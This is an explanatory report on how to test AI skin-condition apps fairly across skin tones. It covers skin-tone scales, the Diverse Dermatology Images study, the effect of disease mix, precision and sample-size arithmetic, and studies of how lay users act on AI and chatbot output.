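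That is a fair defence of rating skin by eye, but a weaker one of using FST as a questionnaire. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* reports only a weak association between FST and a visual colour scale, and the New York colorimeter data are consistent with this. FST is limited even as a guide to cancer risk. *Skin color reporting in basal cell carcinoma-related randomized controlled trials* notes that it correlates with skin cancer risk in white people but did not in groups studied in Thailand, Korea and Colombia.

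The strongest argument for MST is that it can reveal differences in an AI model's scores that FST misses. Weir and colleagues ran an open-source melanoma classifier on 587 dermoscope images of spots they assumed were benign, because a dermatologist had just examined each patient and biopsied anything suspicious. A high score was therefore a potential false alarm. Only type VI stood out when they grouped the images by FST. Grouping by MST showed higher scores for shades 8 and 9, and the score gap between two groups grew more steeply with the difference in shade than it did under FST. A maker who checked only by FST could underestimate how poorly a model works for some users.

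This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because there were only 27 images at shade 8, 11 at shade 9 and none at shade 10. Each patient contributed up to 13 spots, so all the shade 9 images could have come from one person. The comparison also favoured MST because it used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative score curves, which tends to be bigger when groups are small. For groups the size of shades 1 and 9, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.29, compared with roughly 0.13 for groups the size of Fitzpatrick types I and VI.

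Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, found a larger advantage for MST in standardised photos of patients at a Munich hospital. Software calculated ITA from the face or forearm and converted it to each scale. The MST results matched human ratings 89% to 92% of the time, and the FST results 0.5% to 20%. The scoring rule favoured MST, because the team accepted any answer within 10% of the scale, which is about one shade on MST but less than one type on FST. Even with a margin wide enough to allow an error of one type, FST matched only 42% of the time on faces and 6% on arms, so MST kept its lead under a fairer rule, at least in controlled light.

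MST has its own problems. Weir and colleagues could find no public account of how Monk chose or spaced the ten shades. The published validation tested whether people from different groups felt represented by the scale, but did not compare it with measured colour. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Monk himself supplied the expert ratings used as the standard, and the example images show only 19 people.

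*Unifying the spectrum* (Bernat, Bromberg et al., 2026) compared the scales with the forehead readings in an archive of 15,256 skin measurements from 2,113 people. Only three of the ten MST shades matched the measured skin well. Many printers also cannot reproduce the lightest and darkest shades, so paper charts can differ between clinics. FST did no better. In a commonly used picture of the scale, types I and II are lighter than any forehead in the archive, and the step from V to VI is about three times as large as the steps between the lighter types. But the archive covers only China, Iraq, Japan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Thailand and the UK, so it is weak evidence that MST's darkest shades are unrealistic.

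Bernat and colleagues also argue that any scale running only from light to dark leaves out important colour information. At the same lightness, the European participants' foreheads were redder than those of the other groups. ITA can't capture this fully because its formula omits a*, the green-to-red value. The omission is serious for a skin app, which has to recognise redness on every skin tone. Some newer scales start from measured colours, including the one described in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. Bernat and colleagues found that this scale matched real skin better than most, though it favours red undertones over yellow ones. Few researchers have used it yet, so for now it makes more sense to record a* alongside an established scale than to switch.

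### Labelling old images

No method can reliably determine skin tone from a single old photo, so the maker should aim for labels that are reliable across a group. The maker should keep any FST that a clinician recorded in person and note how the clinician obtained it. For the other photos, at least three people from different backgrounds can rate the healthy skin in each image with MST, using the same reference pictures and a written instruction to judge the visible colour.

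The maker can then sort the images into three bands, such as shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, and set aside any image whose raters chose shades in different bands. The number set aside is worth reporting, because a large number makes the counts for each band uncertain. Calculating ITA from pixels is reasonable only when the photo includes a colour card to correct for the lighting. Dermoscope images with no record of the patient's skin tone are best labelled "unknown".

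### Running a new study

When participants attend in person, MST and a colorimeter work well together. The FDA draft on pulse oximeters is a useful model, although it covers a different kind of device. It recommends enrolling at least 150 healthy participants, rating each person's forehead with MST and measuring it to obtain the ITA. At least a quarter of participants should fall in each of the three MST bands above, and at least half of those in the darkest band should have an ITA of −50 degrees or below. The ITA condition stops a company from filling the darkest band with people who only just reach shade 8.

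Together these minimums require at least 12.5% of participants to have very dark skin by ITA. Among the 52 people whom Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured, the share with very dark skin was 4% by the Delfin and 17% by the Nix, so the same group would fail the requirement with one device and meet it with the other. The maker should therefore name the device in the protocol, use the same model at every site and keep the raw L*, a* and b* values so that others can recalculate the result. The Nix costs about $1,500, the Delfin about $8,500 and a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer about $10,000. These prices are modest compared with the cost of a clinical study.

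For the example app, staff should measure the healthy skin beside the spot, because that is the skin in the photo. They should also measure the inner upper arm, which gets little sun, and ask the FST question, which takes a minute and lets the maker compare the results with older datasets.

### Asking users in an app

A phone app has no colorimeter, and the pixel method fails on phone photos, so the practical choice is to ask users to rate their own skin tone. Their answers will be rough. In San Francisco, patients tended to place themselves towards the ends of both scales, while the raters placed them nearer the middle. The patients had no mirror or photo of themselves, so they may have been judging different skin from the patches the raters saw. In Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues' study, people's own FST ratings correlated closely with the experimenters' (0.95), but eight people rated themselves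 type I and the experimenters gave that rating to only three. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* cites a Norwegian study in which women's ratings of their own skin on a ten-point scale had a test–retest reliability of only 0.59.

Bernat and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose FST for large remote surveys because it is simple and widely known. FST suits a survey about sunburn, but it suits the example app less well because the maker needs to know how the skin looks to a camera, and because people in different parts of the world perceive their own type differently (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021, *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI*). The app should show the MST swatches and ask the user to compare them, in daylight, with the skin near the spot. Screens vary in brightness and colour, so the maker should record the phone model with the answer.

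If the app also uses sun sensitivity to estimate cancer risk, it should ask about burning and tanning separately from skin tone and never convert one answer into the other. Before release, the maker can ask participants in its clinical study, whose skin staff have already measured, to choose a swatch, and find out how often their choice falls in the wrong band. A user's choice of swatch is good enough for comparing the app's results across large groups, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one person may use the app, because an error of one shade can put someone near the edge of a band in the wrong one.

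## Testing accuracy by group

An audit shows which groups are missing from the training photos, and a skin tone scale lets the maker sort test photos into groups. The maker still has to test the finished model on each group separately to learn whether the app makes more mistakes for the people its data left out. If the model does worse on one group, the maker also needs to know the cause, because extra photos of dark skin won't fix a model that fails on diseases missing from its training photos.

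### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Much of the argument about skin tone and accuracy goes back to one Stanford dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. It contains photos of spots that doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so a laboratory had confirmed every diagnosis. For each spot on skin of Fitzpatrick type V or VI, they looked for one with the same diagnosis on type I or II skin, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, from the same three-year period. Where no exact match existed, they used a similar diagnosis to keep the ratio of cancers to harmless spots the same. This gave them 208 photos of light skin with 49 cancers, and 207 of dark skin with 48.

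They then tested three models. ModelDerm is an online tool, DeepDerm is a rebuilt version of a well-known 2017 classifier, and the HAM10000 model has the same design as DeepDerm but was trained only on a public set of 10,015 dermoscope images. Three dermatologists judged the same photos. The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless spot. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. All three models had scored at least 0.88 on their original test data.

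| Reader | AUC, types I–II vs V–VI | Sensitivity, I–II vs V–VI | Specificity, I–II vs V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 vs 0.55 | 0.41 vs 0.12 | 0.75 vs 0.89 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 vs 0.50 | 0.69 vs 0.23 | 0.38 vs 0.68 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 vs 0.57 | 0.02 vs 0.06 | 0.99 vs 0.99 |
| Dermatologists, majority vote | 0.75 vs 0.62 | 0.84 vs 0.40 | 0.60 vs 0.79 |

DeepDerm found about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. Some of that difference comes from its cut-off, the score above which it classifies a spot as cancer. Its specificity was higher on dark skin because it generally gave those spots lower scores, so fewer cancers and fewer harmless spots scored above the cut-off. A lower cut-off for dark skin would catch more cancers but also cause more false alarms. It would not fix the underlying problem, because DeepDerm's AUC of 0.50 on dark skin means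 its scores were no better than chance at separating cancers from harmless spots. The HAM10000 model classified nearly everything as harmless in both groups, which is why a maker should look at sensitivity and AUC together.

Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Without new images, three training methods designed to even out performance across data sources made little difference. Further training on DDI photos worked much better, raising DeepDerm's AUC to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's to 0.74 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the right data can close the gap, but weaker evidence that skin tone caused it, because the models also learned about rare diseases and Stanford's way of taking pictures from the DDI photos. Each test also used only a fifth of the photos, which included about ten cancers on dark skin.

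### Whether the two groups had the same cancers

The two skin-tone groups were matched on the share of cancers but not on the types. Of the 49 cancers on light skin, 42 were common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other 32 on dark skin were less common cancers, such as Kaposi sarcoma, that appeared rarely or never in the models' training data. Part of the gap could therefore come from the difference in cancer types rather than skin tone.

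The maker can estimate how large that part is by reweighting. DeepDerm's published percentages imply that on dark skin it found 5 of the 16 common cancers (31%) and 6 of the 32 uncommon ones (19%). If 42 of every 49 cancers on dark skin had been common, as on light skin, its sensitivity there would have been (42 × 31% + 7 × 19%) / 49, or about 29%. The same calculation works for the other readers. (The HAM10000 model found too few cancers to be worth adjusting.)

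| Reader | Light skin | Dark skin, as tested | Dark skin, with the light-skin mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 22% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 29% |
| Dermatologists | 84% | 40% | 58% |

Disease rarity explains about a third of ModelDerm's gap, two fifths of the dermatologists' and a seventh of DeepDerm's. The estimates of the remaining gaps are based on only 16 common cancers. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, an earlier version of the study, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) found that the gap in common cancers was unlikely to be due to chance for DeepDerm (p = 0.007) but could have been for ModelDerm (p = 0.11).

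The category "common cancers" still combines types that AI detects at different rates. According to *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, AI finds 60.3% of squamous cell carcinomas, 83.7% of basal cell carcinomas and 84.2% of melanomas. If squamous cell carcinomas make up 70% of the cancers in one group and 20% in another, and the rest are basal cell carcinomas, the expected sensitivity is 67% in the first group and 79% in the second. This difference would appear even if skin tone had no effect on how well AI detects each type.

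*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends weighted estimates of this kind, but warns that group comparisons can be invalid when the data come from a selected sample, unless the analyst states how the selection worked. DDI contains only spots that a doctor decided to biopsy. If doctors biopsy spots on dark skin later, or only when they look stranger, the two groups differ in ways that weighting by diagnosis will not remove.

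### Disease mix against skin tone

Other researchers have argued that disease mix matters more than skin tone. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, used cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a Google model that chooses among 419 conditions. They counted an answer as right if the model's three best guesses included the top diagnosis from a panel of dermatologists. The model was right in 74% of cases with clinicians' photos and 71% of those with patients' photos.

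The researchers then looked for factors associated with errors. They found an association with disease category, but not with age, sex or skin type. The training data had more acne, eczema and moles than the clinics, which had more infections. When they resampled the test cases to match the disease mix of the training data, accuracy rose to 84% on clinicians' photos and 79% on patients' photos.

Adding training data produced a similar pattern. Accuracy on the remaining cases was 74% and 77% after retraining with a random fifth of the clinics' cases, and 84% and 80% after retraining with a fifth chosen to favour conditions that were scarce in the original data. For the example app, this supports buying photos of particular diseases missing from its training data before buying photos in bulk.

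The study is much less informative about dark skin. Only 63 of the 1,480 cases with a recorded skin type were type V or VI. At an accuracy of about 73%, the margin of error for 63 cases is plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the model could have been ten points worse on the darkest skin without the difference being detectable. The reference diagnosis also came from dermatologists looking at photos, who may overlook redness on dark skin as the model does. Google funded the study, and several of its employees worked on it.

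Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to measure the effects of disease and skin tone separately with public data. They fitted a simple classifier on top of each of four unchanged models: one trained on skin cancer images, two trained on a broad range of skin conditions (DermLIP and MONET) and one general vision model with no skin training (DINOv3). To measure the effect of disease, they compared results on familiar cancer images with results on SCIN, the collection of photos from American web users, which mostly show rashes and infections. For skin tone, they used DDI. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

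| Result | Cancer-trained | DermLIP | MONET | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on cancer images | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Score on SCIN | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Largest gap between skin-tone groups in DDI | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval for that gap | 0.03 to 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The cancer-trained model's score fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and random guessing among SCIN's seven categories would score 0.14. The skin-tone gaps were smaller and inconsistent, with the cancer-trained model doing worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest.

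Kunwor and colleagues also tested whether the cancer-trained model had failed only because it had not been trained on the new labels. For each photo, they found the ten others that the model treated as most similar and calculated the share with the same label. This share was 0.42 above chance on cancer images but 0.06 above chance on SCIN, compared with 0.23 for DermLIP. The cancer-trained model barely distinguished between rashes, so relabelling its outputs would not fix the problem. DermLIP reached 0.41 with only ten labelled examples per category.

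This is strong evidence against building a rash checker on a cancer model. The evidence that disease type affects accuracy more than skin tone does is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. For the other three models, the drop from cancer images to SCIN was 0.16 to 0.18, about the size of their skin-tone gaps. The drop also reflects a difference in cameras, because the cancer images were taken with dermoscopes and the SCIN photos with phones.

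The true skin-tone gaps could be smaller or larger than measured, because each group had only 55 to 77 test images. Kunwor and colleagues measured the gap as the best group's score minus the worst group's, which is above zero even when the groups don't truly differ. With about 16 cancers per group and a true score of 0.65 in all three, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12. But the intervals reach 0.31, so a large real gap is possible. Both datasets are American, and neither allowed a test of dark skin and unfamiliar disease together, as when a person with type VI skin has a rash. Kunwor and colleagues do not dispute that skin tone has an effect, and say that diverse data remain important for checking fairness.

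Several other results point towards a real gap for darker skin:

- Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. They compared the groups as the original studies had reported them, whatever diseases each group contained.
- *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, describes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 biopsy-confirmed images. Its sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were significantly lower on types III to VI.
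- *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found lower performance for skin tones that were scarce in the training data, including very light ones as well as dark ones. The strength of the link varied with the model and with the way of measuring distance between tones.

In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) suggest one way skin tone could matter indirectly. They studied software that outlines a spot before another model classifies it. Errors were much more closely related to the contrast between the spot and the surrounding skin than to skin tone. A brown mole on brown skin and a pale pink spot on pale skin could both be hard to outline. However, their datasets contained very little dark skin, so the weak link with skin tone may not hold for dark skin.

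The evidence supports both effects. Disease mix can ruin a model that trained on the wrong conditions, and skin tone probably adds a moderate gap that nobody has measured well. The example app's maker can separate them by comparing accuracy across bands of skin tone for the same condition, on the same part of the body, photographed with similar phones. If the gap disappears, the maker needs photos of the missing conditions. If it remains, the maker should look at skin tone and whatever goes with it, including low contrast and labels that are less reliable on dark skin. The cause of the gap affects how to repair the app but not what the app may claim, because a person with dark skin whose infection is missed is no better off if the cause was disease mix.

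### Why precision alone misleads

*Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, July 2025) shows how easily a comparison between groups can go wrong. The study trained five models on HAM10000 and tested them on 165 dermoscope images from Bogotá. The best model's precision, the share of flagged spots that were cancer, was 0.897 on lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.484 on darker skin (types IV to VI). The study presents this as substantial racial bias and says that low precision makes a model more likely to classify cancers as benign.

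Low precision means more false alarms. The gap in sensitivity, which reflects missed cancers, was much smaller (0.886 against 0.789). The published figures imply that 79 of the 107 images of lighter skin showed cancer, and 19 of the 58 of darker skin. When three quarters of the spots are cancer, most flags will be right even if the model is mediocre.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
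| Images | 107 | 58 |
| Cancers | 79 | 19 |
| Cancers flagged | 70 | 15 |
| Harmless spots flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 70/79 = 0.886 | 15/19 = 0.789 |
| Specificity | 20/28 = 0.714 | 23/39 = 0.590 |
| Precision | 70/78 = 0.897 | 15/31 = 0.484 |

If 79 of every 107 images of darker skin had shown cancer, and the model's sensitivity and specificity on those images had stayed the same, its precision there would have been about 0.84. So only about 5 points of the 41-point gap in precision between the two groups come from the model doing worse on darker skin. The other 36 come from the groups' different shares of images showing cancer.

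The model may still be worse on darker skin, since both its sensitivity and its specificity were lower there, but 19 cancers are too few to be sure. Morales-Forero and colleagues give a p-value of 0.095 for the difference in sensitivity, but they appear to have counted every image in each group instead of only the cancers. Using only the 79 and 19 cancers in the two groups, the p-value is about 0.26.

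The same arithmetic affects any app that ordinary people use, because few of their spots are cancer:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the example app has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity in every group, and 100,000 people in each of two groups use it once.

| | Group with 1% prevalence | Group with 0.1% prevalence |
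|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Cancers missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 19,800 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 4.6% | 0.5% |

About one flag in 22 is right in the first group, compared with about one in 211 in the second. The app reads photos from both groups equally well, but a flag is much less useful to people in the second. Differences of this size are realistic. Morales-Forero and colleagues cite melanoma rates of 22 per 100,000 in lighter-skinned people and 0.9 per 100,000 in darker-skinned people.

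Low-risk results have the opposite problem. In the second group, 79,920 harmless spots and 5 cancers get a low-risk result, so that result is right more than 99.99% of the time. But an app that told everyone they were fine would be right 99.9% of the time. A maker could therefore advertise a very reliable "low risk" result for people with dark skin while missing most of their cancers. The maker needs to measure sensitivity for each group to detect this failure.

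### How many cancers a test needs

Sensitivity is measured only in people who have the disease, so a study must include enough cancers in each group. Suppose the maker wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the app finds at least 95% of cancers in people with dark skin. If its true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of finding all of *n* cancers would be 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5% at 59 cancers (0.95^59 = 0.048). The maker therefore needs 59 cancers in the group with no misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a study of ordinary users would have to enrol about 59,000 people from that group to expect 59 cancers.

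A good app can easily fail this test by chance. An app with a true sensitivity of 97% has only a 17% chance of finding all 59 cancers. Allowing one or two misses makes a good app more likely to pass, but requires a sample with more cancers.

| Misses allowed | Cancers needed | People needed at 0.1% prevalence | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 97% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
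| 0 | 59 | 59,000 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 93,000 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 124,000 | 28% | 87% |

DDI, the best-known dataset of its kind, has 48 cancers on skin types V and VI. Even if a model found all 48, its maker could conclude with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity on those skin types was above about 94%. To compare groups, the maker needs about 140 cancers in each for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% in one group to 85% in another.

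Results from smaller tests are hard to interpret. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT and three consumer skin apps on 102 DDI photos. Average sensitivity was 43% on skin types I and II, 56% on types III and IV, and 41% on types V and VI. Each group had only 17 cancers, and the same 17 were used to test all four apps, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The overall finding that the apps missed more than half of the cancers is more reliable, and it is enough to rule out relying on them for any skin tone.

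The maker can avoid enrolling 59,000 people by recruiting where cancers are more common. At a clinic where one patient in ten has skin cancer, 590 patients would be enough to expect 59 cancers. But clinic patients' cancers may be more advanced and easier to recognise than the ones people photograph at home, and testing at a clinic doesn't measure how often the app falsely alarms healthy users. A sensible design measures sensitivity on confirmed cancers from several clinics and specificity on ordinary users, then calculates precision from these and the prevalence expected among users. Specificity needs relatively few participants, since testing 400 people without cancer gives a margin of error of about 4 points at a specificity of 80%.

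All of these numbers refer to people, so five photos of one melanoma count as one case. The calculation also treats cancer as a single category, so a maker who wants to claim 95% sensitivity for melanoma in particular needs 59 people with melanoma.

### Tests on realistic cases

A test with enough cases can still overstate the app's accuracy if those cases are too easy. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 skin cancer competition in which the best algorithm scored 82.0% balanced accuracy on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on images chosen to look more like clinical practice.

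In June 2026 *JAMA Dermatology* published a larger comparison by Julien Anriot and colleagues in Lyon, which deliberately included rare and difficult spots and photos of uneven quality. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 652 physicians and three AI systems worked on 1,117 cases, choosing among nine diagnoses. Each case had at least one ordinary photo, a dermoscope image and the patient's details.

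| Reader | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, a recent skin model, using dermoscope images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photos and patient details added | 66.3% |
| All physicians, average | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| An older type of neural network | 56.7% |

On the simpler question of cancer or no cancer, the image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a specificity of 94%, compared with 0.65 and 65% for the physicians. Balanced accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so PanDerm's sensitivity must have been about 70%, which means it missed about three cancers in ten. That may be tolerable in a second opinion for a doctor, but it would be a poor basis for telling a patient at home that a spot is low risk. The maker could lower the cut-off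 to catch more cancers, but would then have to report the specificity at the new cut-off.

Average accuracy across the 1,117 cases is also weak evidence of accuracy for people with dark skin. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that most patients were of European origin and that darker skin types were underrepresented. Many of the cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed were on the hands and feet, where melanoma in people with dark skin often appears. The researchers suggest that public training data contain too few melanomas from these sites.

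PanDerm also got worse when it received ordinary photos and patient details, which the researchers attributed to its training on close-up photos, whereas the test photos were taken from further away. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheaper general-purpose models on 78 cases from SCIN, with and without information such as age, symptoms and skin type. It measured how often a model's list shared at least one condition with the lists of two dermatologists. With the added details, agreement fell from 68% to 65% for Gemini 3 Flash and rose from 57% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If an app will send the model the user's answers as well as photos, a test on photos alone may not show how accurate it will be.

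The same study shows how unreliable the reference answer for rashes can be. A dermatologist's first choice matched the combined first choice of two colleagues only 28.6% of the time, and the best model's did so 29.1% of the time. These cases were harder than most in SCIN, but they show that "as accurate as a dermatologist" does not always mean "usually right". Only about 18 of the 78 people reported type V or VI skin, too few to compare groups.

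### Results to have before making a claim

The maker should fix the groups, the cut-off and the minimum acceptable results before running the test. Otherwise, the maker may be tempted to merge a failing group into a larger one until the average looks acceptable. Each result below is needed for every group in the intended use, with a 95% interval for each estimate. The limits on use should address any group that fails or that the maker can't test.

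| Result for each group | What counts as enough | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with each serious condition, by body site and phone type | Separate people, none of them in the training data | Treating 50 photos of five people as 50 cases |
| Sensitivity for cancer and other urgent conditions, at the cut-off the app will use | A lower limit above the target; for 95%, 59 cases with no misses or 93 with one | Taking 17 out of 17 as proof |
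| Specificity at the same cut-off | A few hundred ordinary users without the disease | Measuring false alarms only on spots that doctors chose to biopsy |
| AUC | Enough cases for a narrow interval | Confusing a badly placed cut-off with a model that can't recognise the disease |
| Accuracy within each condition, and a total weighted to one shared disease mix | The same weights for every group | Blaming skin tone for a difference in disease, or the reverse |
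| Precision, and missed cancers per 100,000 users | A stated prevalence for that group, with its source | Comparing precision between groups with different amounts of disease |
| Undertriage and overtriage | Comparison with clinicians who examined the patient or saw the biopsy result | Hiding dangerous advice inside an average |
| Agreement among the clinicians who set the reference diagnosis | Biopsies or in-person examinations for at least a sample of each group | Rewarding the model for repeating a panel's mistakes |
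| Share of photos the app rejects | Every submitted photo, including unusable ones | Improving a group's score by dropping its difficult photos |

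## Testing what lay users do with the output

The tests described so far score the model's answer to a photo, but not what users do with it. The woman with the mark on her calf still has to read the answer, decide how much to believe it, and either book an appointment or stay at home. In the main experiments, people did much worse at these steps than the tool's accuracy would suggest.

### Naming a condition and choosing what to do

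The Google survey experiment that Sayres and Liu describe measured both results in the same people. The 2,345 American participants had all looked for information about a skin problem in the previous year. Each judged five cases, drawn from 127 patients of a teledermatology service (Lutton 2026, *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*).

Google assigned the participants at random to three groups. The control group searched as they normally would. The AI group saw a list of three to seven conditions that a model had predicted, with textbook photos and notes on symptoms and treatment. The third group used the same screens, but a panel of dermatologists had supplied the conditions, so every entry was correct. That group shows how well people would do if the model never made a mistake.

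Most of the figures below come from Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). The AI group's score for next steps comes from Healio's *AI app use increased patient understanding of skin conditions* (2026). The row for wrong names is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Share of case evaluations | Usual search | AI list | Dermatologists' list |
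|---|---|---|---|
| Named any condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Named a correct condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Named a wrong condition | 33.4% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| Chose the right next step | 60.1% | 58.9% | 63.0% |

The AI list nearly tripled the share of correct names, but it made participants more willing to guess, so wrong names became more common too. When participants saw the dermatologists' list, which contained only correct names, they gave a correct name in 36% of evaluations, declined to name anything in more than a third, and gave a name that did not match the panel's in about a quarter.

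People with a perfect list chose the correct next step about three percentage points more often than the control group (Sayres and Liu give 63.5% for the perfect list, which makes little difference). In this design, then, a model that matched a dermatologist panel would have improved decisions by only about three points. The real model made no significant difference.

The errors also shifted in the more dangerous direction. Compared with the control group, the AI group slightly more often chose steps less urgent than dermatologists advised (30% against 27%) and less often chose steps more urgent than advised (about 11% against 13%, by subtraction).

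A likely reason, according to Sayres and Liu, is that Google wanted to avoid telling people what to do, so the notes described each condition in general terms and did not reflect how severe the user's case was. A user who reads that most moles are harmless does not learn whether her own is dangerous. HCPLive's *Patient Awareness of Dermatologic Conditions Using AI* (2026) reports Sayres's view that later tools may have to guide people through the decision, with clearer recommendations or cues about severity and urgency. A maker who picks a condition list because it seems more cautious than urgency advice leaves the triage to the user.

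The participants judged strangers' skin, with no pain or fear to push them towards a doctor, so the rates may differ in real use. Lutton also reports that the study did not account for skin tone, so it can't show whether the list was less helpful to people with dark skin, or whether the shift towards less urgent choices was larger for cases on dark skin.

### People with their own skin problems

Sayres, Devon-Sand and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Skin Concerns with AI*, tested a similar app on 110 people with skin problems of their own. Many members of the Californian health plan that helped run the study rely on public insurance, and Google translated the app into the participants' four main languages. Using the app was associated with a significant rise in the share who could name their condition (p = 0.011). Sayres and Liu put the rise at 260% but add that the share stayed low. Clinicians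 found the app's predictions consistent with their own assessments 86% of the time.

Participants relied heavily on comparing their skin with the example pictures, so people from underrepresented groups can reach a wrong answer even when the model is right. Suppose the example app lists the correct rash for a man with type VI skin, but every picture beside it shows pink patches on pale skin. His patches look purple or grey, so he rejects the entry. His case would still count as a success in a test of the model's accuracy. The maker therefore has to audit the pictures the app displays as well as those used for training, and will be looking for replacements in the same archives, where images of dark skin are scarce.

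Each participant in the community study saw a clinician immediately after using the app. That protected them, but it also meant nobody had to act on the output alone.

Another Google study does break its results down by skin type, but it measured only satisfaction and preference. In *Searching for Dermatology Information Online using Images vs Text*, Krogue, Sayres and colleagues (2024) asked 372 Americans to look up a real skin problem with ordinary search and with Google Lens. More than 90% were at least somewhat satisfied with each, and people with types V and VI did not differ significantly from people with types I and II. The sample was 86% White, so it probably included few people with dark skin. Satisfaction also doesn't show that people made good decisions, since someone whose infection the search missed can still be happy with the result. Krogue and colleagues acknowledge that they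 could not check whether the results were right.

In the study, people who tried image search first preferred it much more strongly than those who tried it second. Makers who show each participant several versions of an app should therefore randomise the order.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Information can also get lost when a person decides what to tell a chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right action for each on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

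Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

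Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when tested without users, so part of the loss happened before the models answered. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

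Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

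Human testing is slow, and Bean and colleagues checked whether two faster methods could replace it. Exam questions on the same conditions predicted users' performance poorly, and models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where their users scored below 20%. Language models acting as patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied far less than people did, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either every simulated patient chose the right action or none did. The simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship to the human scores. A maker can use simulated patients to find faults early, but not to estimate how many people will make the right choice.

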